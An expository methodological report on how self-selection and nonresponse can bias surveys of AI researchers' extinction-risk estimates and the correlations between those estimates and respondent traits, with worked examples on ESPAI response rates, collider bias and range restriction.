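# Self-selection and nonresponse bias in surveys that link respondents' traits to AI risk estimates

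## What these surveys measure and who answers them

For more than a decade, research groups have asked people who work on AI how likely they think it is to cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, ran with collaborators in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The organisers publish an overall risk estimate and report which traits go with higher or lower estimates. Most of the people they invite never answer. If concern about AI makes people more or less willing to answer, the published results may misstate both what researchers at large believe and which groups worry more.

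### Risk estimates and traits

In this report, a risk estimate is the probability a respondent gives to human extinction or a similarly severe outcome caused by AI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked each respondent to the 2023 ESPAI one of three versions of the question. The most general version was about the probability that future AI advances will cause extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers to it had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

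Those two numbers differ because the answers are so spread out. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compared the researchers' answers with those of 241 language models and found that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. With a spread that wide, the mean depends heavily on how many people with high estimates take part. The median is less sensitive to this because it depends only on how many answers fall on either side of it.

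Wording also affects the estimates. Another version of the 2023 question asked about human inability to control future AI systems causing the same outcome. This is a special case of the general question, so it cannot be more probable, yet its median (10%) and mean (19.4%) were higher. Different people, chosen at random, answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent. Elsewhere in the survey, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%. Means from the same pool of researchers thus ranged from 9% to 19% depending on the question, so a gap of a few points between two surveys may not be due to who answered them.

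Some surveys that people cite in this debate contain no risk estimates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three kinds of AI risk that concerned them most over the next five years, and 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks. A person can leave extinction off such a list and still give it a 10% chance, because the list ranks concerns and doesn't record probabilities.

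A trait is anything about a respondent that might be associated with their risk estimate, such as seniority, a job in industry rather than at a university, the region where they studied, or how much they have thought about the subject. Analysts group respondents by a trait and compare their risk estimates. ESPAI, for instance, includes a question on how much thought respondents have given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, with five options from "very little" to "a great deal". Grace and colleagues noted that participants who had thought more about AI risks seemed to give higher estimates.

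That correlation may arise because thinking about the subject raises people's estimates, or because people who are already alarmed think about it more. Neither may be true of researchers in general, and the correlation may appear only because, among those who had thought a lot about the subject, the worried were more likely to answer the survey.

Some traits make that last possibility easier to check than others. Citation counts are public, so the organisers could compare those who answered with everyone they had contacted. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that authors with more than 1,000 citations took part at 69% of the base rate. No public record shows how much thought nonrespondents have given to machine intelligence or what their risk estimates would be, so the only data on either come from people who answered.

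### From a population to a set of answers

The *target population* is the group a survey is meant to describe, such as all active AI researchers. The *sampling frame* is the list from which the organisers invite people. For the 2023 ESPAI, this was everyone who had published in 2022 at one of six venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. Researchers who published only elsewhere that year, or not at all, could not be invited. The 2024 survey's organisers think their sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at these venues, according to the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio. A higher response rate would not fix this, because the missing researchers were never on the list.

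People drop out at every step after the sampling frame is built. In 2023, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Emails to 1,607 of those addresses bounced or failed, leaving 18,459 working addresses. The researchers received 2,778 responses.

The *response rate* is the number of people who answered divided by the number invited, and the trouble is in the word "invited". Grace and colleagues divided by working addresses:

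2,778 ÷ 18,459 = 15.0%

Counting every email sent, failed ones included, gives a lower figure:

2,778 ÷ 20,066 = 13.8%

One could also divide by all 21,800 names, which gives 12.7%. Working addresses are the right base for measuring how people respond once an invitation reaches them, although an email that does not bounce may still go unread in a spam folder. The full list of names is the better base for measuring how much of the sampling frame the survey covers. Rates calculated on different bases are not comparable.

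*Unit nonresponse* occurs when an invited person does not take the survey. In 2023, 15,681 of the 18,459 people with working addresses did not take it. *Item nonresponse* occurs when someone takes the survey but skips a question or leaves before reaching it. Item nonresponse was low. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a methodological defence of the series, an average of 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 95% of those who answered anything reached the last page.

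The organisers randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of the extinction question. The general version received 1,321 answers and the other two received 661 and 655, for a total of 2,637, or 95% of respondents. The 1,321 figure therefore does not mean that half the respondents refused the general version. Random assignment makes each group smaller but no less representative of those who took part.

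AI Impacts estimates that about 15% of people who look at the questions leave without answering any. They count as unit nonresponse, but they are a borderline case because, unlike people who ignored the email, they had some idea of what they were declining.

Nonresponse can bias a survey through *self-selection*, where people decide whether to take part for reasons connected with what the survey measures. If the 15,681 researchers who did not respond were simply busier that week, for reasons unrelated to AI, their absence would only make the survey's estimates somewhat less precise.

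*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard University whose audience answered a version of the ESPAI extinction question beforehand. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers. Self-selection probably explains part of the difference, since everyone in the audience had chosen to attend. But the two groups also came from different populations, the wording and answer format had changed, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys, so the gap can't be used to measure the effect of self-selection.

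Self-selection is harder to see in an email survey, though organisers have long known about it. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early survey for Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Their *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), in the version now online, reproduces the letter they sent to the 100 most-cited people in the field. In it they warned that the results would reflect researchers' real views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion", and they asked for an answer "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". They were right to appeal to people whose opinion of the subject gave them a reason not to answer, but their warning overstates the need for a high response rate. A 15% response would be adequate if the decision to answer had no connection with a person's views, and an 80% response could still mislead if the missing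 fifth all thought alike.

A normal response rate does not show whether the people who answered were more worried than those who did not. AI Impacts points to a 2003 analysis by Hamilton, which found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys and suggested that a rate of around 10% is to be expected when more than 20,000 people are invited. The 2023 survey did rather well by that standard, but the comparison concerns only the organisers' effort and the patience of the people they invited.

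### The main surveys

The table compares the ESPAI rounds with four other surveys. Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up to the 2016 ESPAI in 2019, but reworded or altered many of the questions, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). O'Donovan and colleagues published a survey in 2025 that was 53% larger than the 2023 ESPAI but had a response rate of about 4%. Field's survey, also from 2025, had 111 respondents. The ESPAI respondent counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Rows marked "history" record opinion from before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and should not be quoted as current opinion. A tilde marks a number calculated from other published figures, and a dash means there is no figure.

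| Survey | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Recruitment route | Headline risk figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, before 2014 (history) | 100 in the most-cited group | – | – | Letters to selected groups, among them the 100 most-cited researchers | – |
| ESPAI 2016 (history) | ~1,700 | 352 | 21% | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | Median 5% for "extremely bad" outcomes |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 (history) | – | – | – | Follow-up to ESPAI 2016 | – |
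| ESPAI 2022 (history) | ~4,300 | 738 | 17% | Random half of authors at NeurIPS and ICML | Median 5%, mean 15.7% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 20,066 emails, 18,459 working | 2,778 | 15.0% of working addresses | All reachable authors at six venues | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| ESPAI 2024 (published 2026) | 19,874 addresses | 2,052, of whom 1,580 kept | 10% | Authors at the same six venues | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
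| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2025 | ~100,000 | ~4,250 | about 4% | Population selected by the authors | No probability; see below |
| Field, 2025 | – | 111 | – | – | – |

Portfolio cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, evidently the one by O'Donovan and colleagues, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. That 3% is a share of respondents, whereas ESPAI's 5% or 10% is a probability. Both could be accurate for the same population, although people have compared them as if they conflicted.

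Comparing the 2024 response rate with 2023's also depends on how failed emails are counted. According to Portfolio's account, invitations went to 19,874 addresses and 2,052 responses came back, a rate of 10.3%. The account does not mention subtracting failed emails. If none were subtracted, the comparable 2023 rate is 13.8%, not the familiar 15%. Assuming that emails failed at the same 8% rate in both years, the 2024 rate would be about 11.2% of working addresses, against 15.0% in 2023. Participation fell by about a quarter on either method. It fell by nearly a third only if the 19,874 already excludes failed emails.

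The organisers discovered that they had invited some people by mistake, and after removing them they analysed 1,580 of the 2,052 responses. Dividing 1,580 by 19,874 gives a response rate of 8%, which is too low because the 19,874 still includes the people invited by mistake. If those people answered about as often as everyone else, the response rate among the intended participants is still about 10%.

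### The average and the correlation

Self-selection and nonresponse can bias both the average risk estimate and its correlation with a trait, and the two biases are easy to confuse. The average is biased if researchers as a whole are more or less worried than those who responded. The correlation is biased if the difference between, say, industry and academic researchers is larger, smaller or reversed in the target population.

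Nonresponse can bias a survey's average without biasing the correlation between a trait and concern about AI. Suppose that worried researchers are twice as likely to answer as unworried ones, in both companies and universities. The published average will then be too high. But the odds of high concern among respondents are doubled in both groups, so the odds ratio (the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other) is the same as if everyone had answered.

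Self-selection can also distort a comparison between groups while leaving the overall average accurate. Suppose that worried people in companies tend to respond, perhaps because they have few other places to speak, while in universities unworried people tend to respond, perhaps because they are tired of the subject and want to correct the record. These errors push the overall average in opposite directions and may cancel out, but the survey would still show a large gap between industry and academia that does not exist.

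Evidence that a survey's average is unbiased does not show that its correlations are unbiased. AI Impacts argues at length that an excess of worried respondents does not explain the 5% median. That may well be right, but it would not show whether senior researchers are less worried than junior ones or whether the worried senior researchers were just slower to reply.

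## How selective response changes a correlation

### The bias of a mean

Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, write the effect of nonresponse on a survey's average as a product:

bias of the respondents' mean = nonresponse rate × (respondents' mean − nonrespondents' mean)

They illustrate it with invented figures for spending on clothes. If 95% of people respond and average $201, while the missing 5% average $501, the respondents' mean is $15 too low. If only 60% respond and still average $201, but the missing 40% average $228, the mean is $10.80 too low, so the survey with the lower response rate is more accurate.

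This version sorts everyone into permanent respondents and permanent nonrespondents. A researcher who ignores an invitation in the week of a conference deadline might have answered it a month later, so it is more realistic to give each person a *response propensity*, the probability that this person answers if invited. Call the propensity p and the risk estimate y. Someone with a propensity of 20% is twice as likely to end up in the published mean as someone with 10%, so in a large survey the published mean is approximately

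average of (p × y) ÷ average of p

Subtracting the true mean, which is the average of y, leaves the bias:

bias ≈ [average of (p × y) − (average of p) × (average of y)] ÷ average of p

The expression in square brackets is the definition of the covariance of p and y, which is positive if people with high risk estimates tend to have high propensities. So:

bias ≈ covariance of propensity and risk estimate ÷ mean propensity

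In *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, Flygare and Hedlin credit this formula to Bethlehem and point out that nonresponse itself makes its covariance term hard to estimate. Survey organisers know only the mean propensity, which is roughly the response rate.

Suppose, for illustration, that response propensities average 15% with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, that risk estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that the correlation between the two is 0.2. The covariance is 0.2 × 7.5 × 20 = 30, and dividing by 15 gives a bias of 2 points in the mean. If the true mean were 14%, the survey would report 16%.

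For a given share of concerned researchers, the bias depends on the *selection ratio*, which is concerned people's propensity to answer divided by unconcerned people's, and not on the overall response rate. If a duller invitation halved everyone's propensity, the covariance would halve along with the mean propensity in the denominator, and the bias would stay the same. If 40% of researchers are concerned and the selection ratio is 2, about 57% of respondents will be concerned, whether the two propensities are 20% and 10% or 2% and 1%.

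A high response rate limits how large the bias can be. If 40% of researchers are concerned and 80% of all researchers respond, between 25% and 50% of respondents must be concerned. At a 15% response rate, that share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Evidence from surveys on other subjects fits the algebra. *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias* (Groves and Peytcheva, 2008) combined 59 studies designed to measure nonresponse bias. It found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the bias, according to the National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013). The same review describes an experiment that compared Pew Research Center's usual five-day poll, which had a 25% response rate, with a slower, more rigorous version that reached 50%. The two showed no statistically significant difference in 77 of 84 comparisons and differed by 4 to 8 percentage points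 in the other seven.

Surveys of volunteering are a less reassuring precedent. People who volunteer are also more willing to answer surveys, so as response rates fell, volunteers probably made up a growing share of respondents. The National Research Council adds that this difference in willingness exists within demographic groups, so the usual adjustments for age, sex and so on cannot remove it. A survey of AI researchers about AI could resemble either the volunteering surveys or Pew's. Pew's questions covered many topics, most of them with no obvious link to a person's willingness to take a poll, while a researcher's opinion of AI risk could well affect whether they think a survey on the future of AI is worth their time. A 15% response rate is not evidence that this happened, but it is low enough that it easily could have.

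### Response that depends on the trait, on concern, or on both

Correlations need a different analysis from means, because they can remain accurate even when the means are badly biased. According to the National Research Council, the survey methodologist Andy Peytchev thought researchers had not studied nonresponse bias in associations enough.

In an imaginary population of 1,000 researchers, 200 have studied AI risk and 800 have not. In each group, 40% are concerned, meaning that their risk estimate is 10% or higher. That makes 80 concerned researchers among those who have studied the subject and 320 among those who have not. Studying AI risk therefore has no association with concern, and the odds ratio is 1.

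Suppose first that only the trait affects response. People who have studied AI risk respond at a rate of 40% and everyone else at 10%, regardless of how concerned they are. The survey receives 80 answers from each group, and 32 of each 80 come from concerned people, so it correctly finds that 40% of each group is concerned. The sample greatly overrepresents people who have studied AI risk, but the comparison between the groups is accurate.

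If instead only concern affects response, with a selection ratio of 2, the concerned share rises to 57% in both groups, so there is still no association. Jiang and Ding (2016) prove in *The Directions of Selection Bias* that, for any population, if response depends on only one of the two variables, the odds ratio among respondents equals the odds ratio in the population.

A survey can show a misleading correlation between a trait and AI risk estimates when both affect who responds. Participation is then a *collider*, a variable that two others influence, so called because the arrows from those two variables meet at it in a causal diagram. The false association that can result is called *collider bias*.

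Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017), in *Collider scope*, show how selection can create a correlation, using two independent coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one lands heads. Someone who hears the bell and sees a tail on one coin knows that the other is a head, so the coins are negatively correlated among the tosses that ring the bell. The same bias arises in a survey answered only by people with at least one reason to respond. A respondent who has never studied AI risk is more likely to have replied out of concern about it than one who has.

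The idea goes back to a 1946 paper by Berkson about hospital patients, and this kind of collider bias is also called Berkson's paradox. He considered diabetes and inflammation of the gallbladder, two diseases that are unrelated in the general population but can each put a person in hospital. The two may be associated among hospital patients, and Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016) note in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* that the association can be positive or negative, depending on how patients come to be in the sample. Sociologists also call collider bias *endogenous selection bias*, and Elwert and Winship (2014) describe it in *Endogenous Selection Bias* as a central problem for causal inference.

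Selective response can bias a correlation even if neither the trait nor concern about AI directly affects the decision to respond. Researchers who already know of AI Impacts may be more likely to open its emails and also more worried about AI, while company employees may hesitate to answer outside surveys. Concern would then be linked to response only through familiarity with the organisers, but a comparison of worry in companies and universities could still be biased. Nguyen and colleagues derive formulas for several indirect relationships like this.

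### The odds-ratio identity

Whether collider bias creates, hides or reverses an association between a trait and concern about AI risk depends on the response propensities of four groups. If the trait is having studied AI risk, let s11 be the response propensity of concerned people who have studied it, s10 that of unconcerned people who have studied it, s01 that of concerned people who have not, and s00 that of unconcerned people who have not.

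The number of respondents from each group is the number of people in it multiplied by its propensity. The population odds ratio, with N for the number of people, is (N11 × N00) ÷ (N10 × N01). Replacing each N with N × s gives the odds ratio among respondents, and the propensities separate out as a single factor:

sample odds ratio = population odds ratio × (s11 × s00) ÷ (s10 × s01)

Jiang and Ding describe this identity as well known and include a short proof. *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies* calls the factor the "selection bias odds ratio". Dividing an observed odds ratio by this factor gives a corrected one. Analysts can also use this division to work out how strong selection would have to be to account for the entire observed association.

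The factor equals s11/s10 divided by s01/s00, which is the selection ratio among people with the trait divided by the selection ratio among people without it. The odds ratio is therefore unbiased whenever the two ratios are equal, however large they are. Doubling all four propensities leaves the factor unchanged, so it does not depend on the overall response rate.

The table applies three patterns of response to the 1,000 researchers. Under the first, concerned people who have studied AI risk have a 40% chance of answering, and everyone else has a 10% chance. Under the additive pattern, each attribute adds 20 percentage points to a starting propensity of 10%. Under the multiplicative pattern, each attribute doubles it. The upper rows show how many people answer, with propensities in brackets.

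| | Population | One keen group | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studied AI risk, concerned | 80 | 32 (40%) | 40 (50%) | 32 (40%) |
| Studied AI risk, not concerned | 120 | 12 (10%) | 36 (30%) | 24 (20%) |
| Not studied, concerned | 320 | 32 (10%) | 96 (30%) | 64 (20%) |
| Not studied, not concerned | 480 | 48 (10%) | 48 (10%) | 48 (10%) |
| Concerned share, studied | 40% | 73% | 53% | 57% |
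| Concerned share, not studied | 40% | 40% | 67% | 57% |
| Concerned share, everyone | 40% | 52% | 62% | 57% |
| Odds ratio | 1 | 4 | 0.56 | 1 |

When one group is keen to respond, the selection ratio is 4 among people who have studied AI risk and 1 among those who have not, so the odds ratio in the survey is 4, although the true value is 1. The difference arises only because 80 people found the survey unusually interesting, but an analyst would conclude that studying AI risk goes with far greater concern.

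The additive pattern has the opposite result, although both attributes make people more likely to respond. Among researchers who have not studied AI risk, concern raises the probability of responding from 10% to 30%, a selection ratio of 3. Among those who have, the same 20-point increase raises it from 30% to 50%, a ratio of 1.67. The survey therefore overstates concern most among people who have not studied AI risk, which makes studying it appear to be associated with less concern.

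The additive pattern can also conceal a real association. It multiplies the odds ratio by 5/9 (about 0.56), so a true odds ratio of 1.8 would appear as 1. For example, if 40% of the researchers who have not studied AI risk are concerned, against 54.5% of those who have, the true odds ratio is 1.8, but 67% of respondents in both groups would be concerned. The organisers would report no association and could not detect the error from the answers alone.

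Under the multiplicative pattern, the selection ratio is 2 in both groups. The survey's estimate of concern is 17 points too high, but its estimate of the association is correct.

### Predicting the direction of the bias

The four propensities are unknown, but Jiang and Ding prove that weaker information is sometimes enough to determine the direction of the bias. When the effects of the trait and concern on response simply add up, the odds ratio among respondents cannot be higher than the true one if both raise response, and cannot be lower if one raises it and the other lowers it.

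The second result might apply to seniority. Highly cited authors were less likely to answer the 2023 ESPAI. In an invented example where concern makes people more likely to answer, the response rates are 15% for unconcerned junior researchers, 25% for concerned juniors, 10% for unconcerned seniors and 20% for concerned seniors. The factor is then (0.20 × 0.15) ÷ (0.10 × 0.25) = 1.2. If the true odds ratio for concern among seniors relative to juniors were 0.7, the odds ratio among respondents would be 0.84, and the survey would understate the difference.

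Jiang and Ding show that the same directions hold if the effects add up on the log-odds scale, as an ordinary logistic regression without an interaction term assumes, but the size of the bias can be very different. If each attribute triples the odds of answering, starting from a propensity of 10%, the four propensities are 10%, 25%, 25% and 50%, and the factor is 0.8. Starting from 1%, the factor is about 0.96. When hardly anyone answers, multiplying the odds is almost the same as multiplying the probability, which doesn't change the odds ratio. So under this pattern, the correlation would be less biased in a survey with a very low response rate.

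These results assume that the two effects do not reinforce each other much, which is questionable for AI surveys. Someone who is worried and has spent years on the subject may feel a duty to reply that neither attribute alone would produce. Even then, the direction of the bias is not obvious. If 10% of people with neither attribute respond and 30% of people with only one do, 90% of those with both would have to respond for the odds ratio to be unbiased. At 60%, the survey would still understate the association, even though that rate is well above the 50% expected if the two effects simply added together.

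Knowing how response rates vary with the trait isn't enough to work out how selective response has changed the correlation. If the organisers could look up which of the 1,000 researchers had studied AI risk, then with one keen group they would find response rates of 22% among those who had and 10% among those who had not. The rates would be 38% and 18% under the additive pattern, and 28% and 14% under the multiplicative pattern. In every case, people who had studied the subject respond at about twice the rate of the others, yet the survey's odds ratios are 4, 0.56 and 1 respectively. To tell these cases apart, the organisers would need to know how concern affects response within each group.

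This is the difficulty with ESPAI's correlation between thinking about AI risks and giving higher estimates. One keen group could have produced it from nothing, but if interest and worry each added separately to the chance of a reply, the true association would be stronger than the published one. The assumption that worried people answer more often, which critics and defenders of these surveys tend to argue about, fits both stories. (There are other ways to get a false correlation, such as pooling safety researchers with everyone else.)

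### How large the distortion is in practice

The factors of 4 and 0.56 come from invented propensities. Measuring a real factor requires data on people missing from the sample, and medical studies sometimes have such data.

Munafò and colleagues used a British study that had followed mothers and children since the early 1990s. A smaller study within it included 1,018 mother-and-child pairs, chosen because DNA samples were available from several ages. Mothers who had smoked were less likely to be in the smaller study (odds ratio 0.59), and mothers with a degree were more likely to be (odds ratio 1.86). The odds ratio between smoking and having a degree was 0.45 in the full study and 0.61 in the smaller one. Because the two attributes affected selection in opposite directions, Jiang and Ding's result would predict a higher odds ratio in the smaller study. It was higher by a factor of about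 1.4, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.44 to 0.84, so chance alone could explain the change.

Munafò and colleagues also looked at a genetic score for smoking. The score was not associated with education in the full study (odds ratio 1.01) but was in the smaller one (1.20, with an interval from 1.02 to 1.41). A researcher with only the smaller study would have reported a statistically significant association that the full study does not support.

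*Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* reports a smaller distortion in the association between smoking and a type of bowel examination. The odds ratio was 0.76 among people who agreed to let researchers link their answers to health-insurance records and 0.69 in the whole data set, so selection raised it by a factor of 1.1.

Factors of 1.1 and 1.4 could create or hide a weak association but not a strong one. Both figures may understate the bias in AI surveys, because everyone in these comparisons had already joined a study. Even the full data omit people who ignored the first invitation, and they are the large majority of those invited to an AI survey.

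Selection bias too small to matter in most AI surveys can produce false findings in very large medical studies. Munafò and colleagues simulated a study that invited 9 million people and enrolled about 500,000, roughly the size of UK Biobank, a British health database with a 5% response rate. They tested for an association between a genetic score and an outcome that were unrelated. The score affected participation only through a characteristic with which it had a correlation of 0.1. When that characteristic and the outcome both had strong effects on participation, only 45 of 100 confidence intervals contained the true value of zero, where about 95 should have. The average bias in the regression coefficient was only −0.003, but with half a million participants, even a bias that small can be statistically significant. With the 1,321 answers to ESPAI's general extinction question in 2023, a correlation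 coefficient would have a standard error of nearly 0.03, so selection would have to be much stronger to produce a misleading result.

### Selection on the estimate itself

Dividing people into concerned and unconcerned throws away information, so an analyst may prefer to keep the risk estimates as numbers and fit a regression line. The slope is how many points the average estimate changes for each one-step increase in the trait. If the trait has only two values, the slope is the difference between the two group means.

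Winship and Mare (1992), in *Models for Sample Selection Bias*, give the general warning that inferences are biased when selection is not independent of the outcome, here the risk estimate. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, work out the size of the bias for one model. They let the probability of response depend on the trait x and the outcome y as follows:

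log(probability of response) = δ0 + δ1·x + δ2·y + δ3·x·y

The coefficient δ3 measures whether the outcome affects response more strongly at high values of the trait. If the outcomes are normally distributed around the regression line, with the same variance σ² everywhere, then:

slope among respondents = true slope + δ3 × σ²

intercept among respondents = true intercept + δ2 × σ²

Suppose that risk estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points around the line, so σ² is 400, and that each extra point on the estimate makes a person about 1% likelier to answer (δ2 = 0.01). If this effect is the same at every value of the trait, the whole line moves up by 4 points and its slope does not change. But if the effect grows by half a percentage point with each step of the trait (δ3 = 0.005), the slope is 2 points per step too steep. As with the odds ratio, the association is biased because the effect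 of the estimate on response differs between people with different values of the trait.

Real risk estimates do not meet the condition of equal variance around the regression line. Most are low, with a long tail of higher values. With such data, selection on the estimate can distort the slope even if people with the same estimate are equally likely to respond in every group.

Suppose that among researchers who have not studied AI risk, 90% give an estimate of 5% and 10% give an estimate of 50%. Among those who have studied it, the shares are 70% and 30%. The mean estimates are 9.5% and 18.5%, a difference of 9 percentage points. Now suppose that in both groups, people with the high estimate are twice as likely to respond as people with the low one. The means become 13.2% and 25.8%, and the difference grows to 12.6 points. The odds ratio between having studied AI risk and giving the high estimate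 does not change, because selective response doubles the odds of a high estimate in both groups. But estimates vary more among people who have studied the subject, so the same selective response raises their mean by more. The median is 5% in both groups, with or without selective response.

A sharp cut-off in who responds can instead shrink the difference between groups. Suppose that equal numbers of people without the trait give estimates of 0%, 10% and 20%, and equal numbers of people with it give 20%, 30% and 40%. The means are 10% and 30%. If everyone with an estimate below 20% dismisses the survey as silly and doesn't respond, the only respondents without the trait are those who estimate 20%, while everyone with the trait still responds. The difference between the means falls from 20 points to 10.

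Selective response can also bias the ratio of two groups' probabilities. If 40% of one group and 20% of another are concerned, the first group is twice as likely to be concerned. With a selection ratio of 2 in both groups, the shares among respondents are 57% and 33%, so the first group seems only 1.7 times as likely to be concerned. Gkatzionis and colleagues confirm that the ratio of probabilities, unlike the odds ratio, can be biased even when the trait and the outcome do not interact in their effect on response.

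### Range restriction

A correlation coefficient can change even when the regression slope is correct. The coefficient measures how closely the points follow the line, and this depends partly on how widely the trait varies in the sample. With b for the slope, SD for the standard deviation of the trait and σ for the spread of estimates around the line:

correlation = b × SD ÷ √(b² × SD² + σ²)

If response depends on the trait alone, b and σ stay the same among respondents, but SD may change. When people at one end of the scale are missing, SD falls and the correlation falls with it. Statisticians call this *range restriction*.

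ESPAI includes a five-option question on how much thought respondents have given to smarter-than-human machines. Suppose that researchers at large would spread evenly over the options, that each step up the scale adds 5 points to the average risk estimate, and that estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points within each option. The standard deviation of the trait is then 1.41 steps, and its correlation with risk estimates is 0.33. If only people in the top three options take the survey, the standard deviation of the trait falls to 0.82 steps and the correlation to 0.20, even though each step still adds 5 points. The squared correlation, which measures how much of the variation in risk estimates goes with having thought about the subject, would be 4% instead of 11%.

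Selective response can also make the range of a trait too wide. Suppose only people at the two extreme options answered, perhaps because enthusiasts were keen to reply and everyone else had to be paid. The standard deviation of the trait would then be 2 steps and the correlation would rise to 0.45, again with no change in the slope.

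## Choosing whom to invite and what the invitation says

Organisers can try to reduce selective response before anyone answers. How they recruit determines who can be in the sample, and the wording of the invitation determines how much people know about the survey when they decide whether to take it.

### Inviting every author at named venues

ESPAI's organisers invite people based on where they have published, regardless of opinion or reputation, so a student who contributed to a single paper counts as much as the head of a laboratory. This method reaches many people early in their careers. Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years.

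A mechanical rule like this stops organisers from favouring people who agree with them. It also produces a list of everyone invited, which they need to calculate a response rate or look up the people who did not reply. But the list omits most policy specialists and the many engineers who build AI systems without writing papers.

The choice of venues seems to matter little. When Grace and colleagues went from two venues to six in 2023, they checked whether respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the original two, differed from the full sample. Opinions were very similar in the comparisons they made. This check can't show whether people who don't publish at any conference hold different opinions.

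The 2024 survey had two opposite coverage problems. One was that the organisers invited some people by mistake when they sent it out in December 2024. They later discarded these people's 472 responses, which were 23% of the total. If the people invited by mistake replied at the same rate as everyone else, about 4,600 of the 19,874 invitations went to the wrong people. Discarding their responses corrects the error, provided that the organisers identify them from publication records and not from their survey answers.

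Deleting answers does not correct for people missing from the invitation list. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), they probably include many researchers at the frontier companies building the most advanced AI systems.

Some evidence suggests that this group thinks differently. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI progress would become explosive. The sample is small, and expecting fast progress is not the same as expecting a catastrophe, so the interviews don't show whether frontier staff would give higher risk estimates. They do suggest that it is risky to treat company researchers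 who publish as representative of those who don't.

An incomplete invitation list can distort a correlation more than an average. Suppose that 30% of AI researchers work in industry, that half of these never publish, and that the unpublished half give risk estimates 10 points higher than everyone else. A survey that invites only published authors would miss 15% of the population even if everyone invited answered, and its overall mean would be 1.5 points too low. Its mean for industry would be 5 points too low, so it would show no difference between industry and academia when the true gap is 5 points.

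### Inviting a panel of experts

Organisers can instead select people for their expertise, which lets them reach specialists who do not publish at AI conferences. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read their peers' reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, two groups at MIT ran the study in late 2025, and the panel's members came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, government and civil society.

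Of the 272 panellists, 269 had worked on AI risk for at least two years, 231 had produced three or more substantial works, and 228 had done both. Everyone therefore had at least one of these qualifications, and three people qualified on their publications alone.

This panel includes policy specialists whom ESPAI would miss, and 9 of the 227 members with a recorded employer worked at frontier AI companies. But it leaves out almost everyone in AI who does not work on risk, so its average cannot represent AI researchers in general. Researchers also cannot use the panel to test whether working on AI risk goes with greater concern, because 98.9% of its members had been doing such work for years. This is an extreme case of range restriction, which means that the trait barely varies within the sample.

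Selecting panellists by expertise also gives the organisers' contacts a larger role. Of the 211 panellists with a recorded region, 15 were from Oceania and only 17 from Asia. IDM notes that three of the study's core authors work at the University of Queensland in Australia. The organisers' contacts may explain these numbers, but so could a shortage of Asian researchers who specialise in AI risk. If people tend to know colleagues who share their outlook, a panel recruited this way will lean towards the organisers' opinions without anyone intending it.

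The Forecasting Research Institute runs another invited panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly asks computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy specialists for forecasts. Recruiting by profession lets the institute include company researchers who have stopped publishing. But joining LEAP is a much larger commitment than answering one questionnaire, so it probably appeals most to people who enjoy forecasting. Comparisons between the professions can still be informative, but the average for "experts" depends on how many of each the institute recruited, and adding 50 economists could change it even if nobody revised a forecast.

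### Open links and event audiences

The cheapest way to recruit is to publish a link and ask people to pass it on. ESPAI's organisers instead send each person a private link. AI Impacts mentions that a few people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited; with an open link, they could have forwarded the survey to those colleagues themselves.

Forwarding a survey link can compound any existing selection. Suppose that organisers invite 1,000 researchers, of whom 40% are concerned, and that 20% of the concerned and 10% of the unconcerned reply. Of the 140 respondents, 80 are concerned, or 57%. If each of the 80 then persuades one colleague to answer, and three quarters of these colleagues are concerned too, the share rises to 64%. Colleagues also tend to have similar jobs and interests, so forwarding brings in clusters of people who have both the trait and the concern.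 In the earlier example, the keen group created a correlation in this way where none existed. Because nobody knows how many people saw the link, organisers cannot calculate a response rate and have no list of nonrespondents to study.

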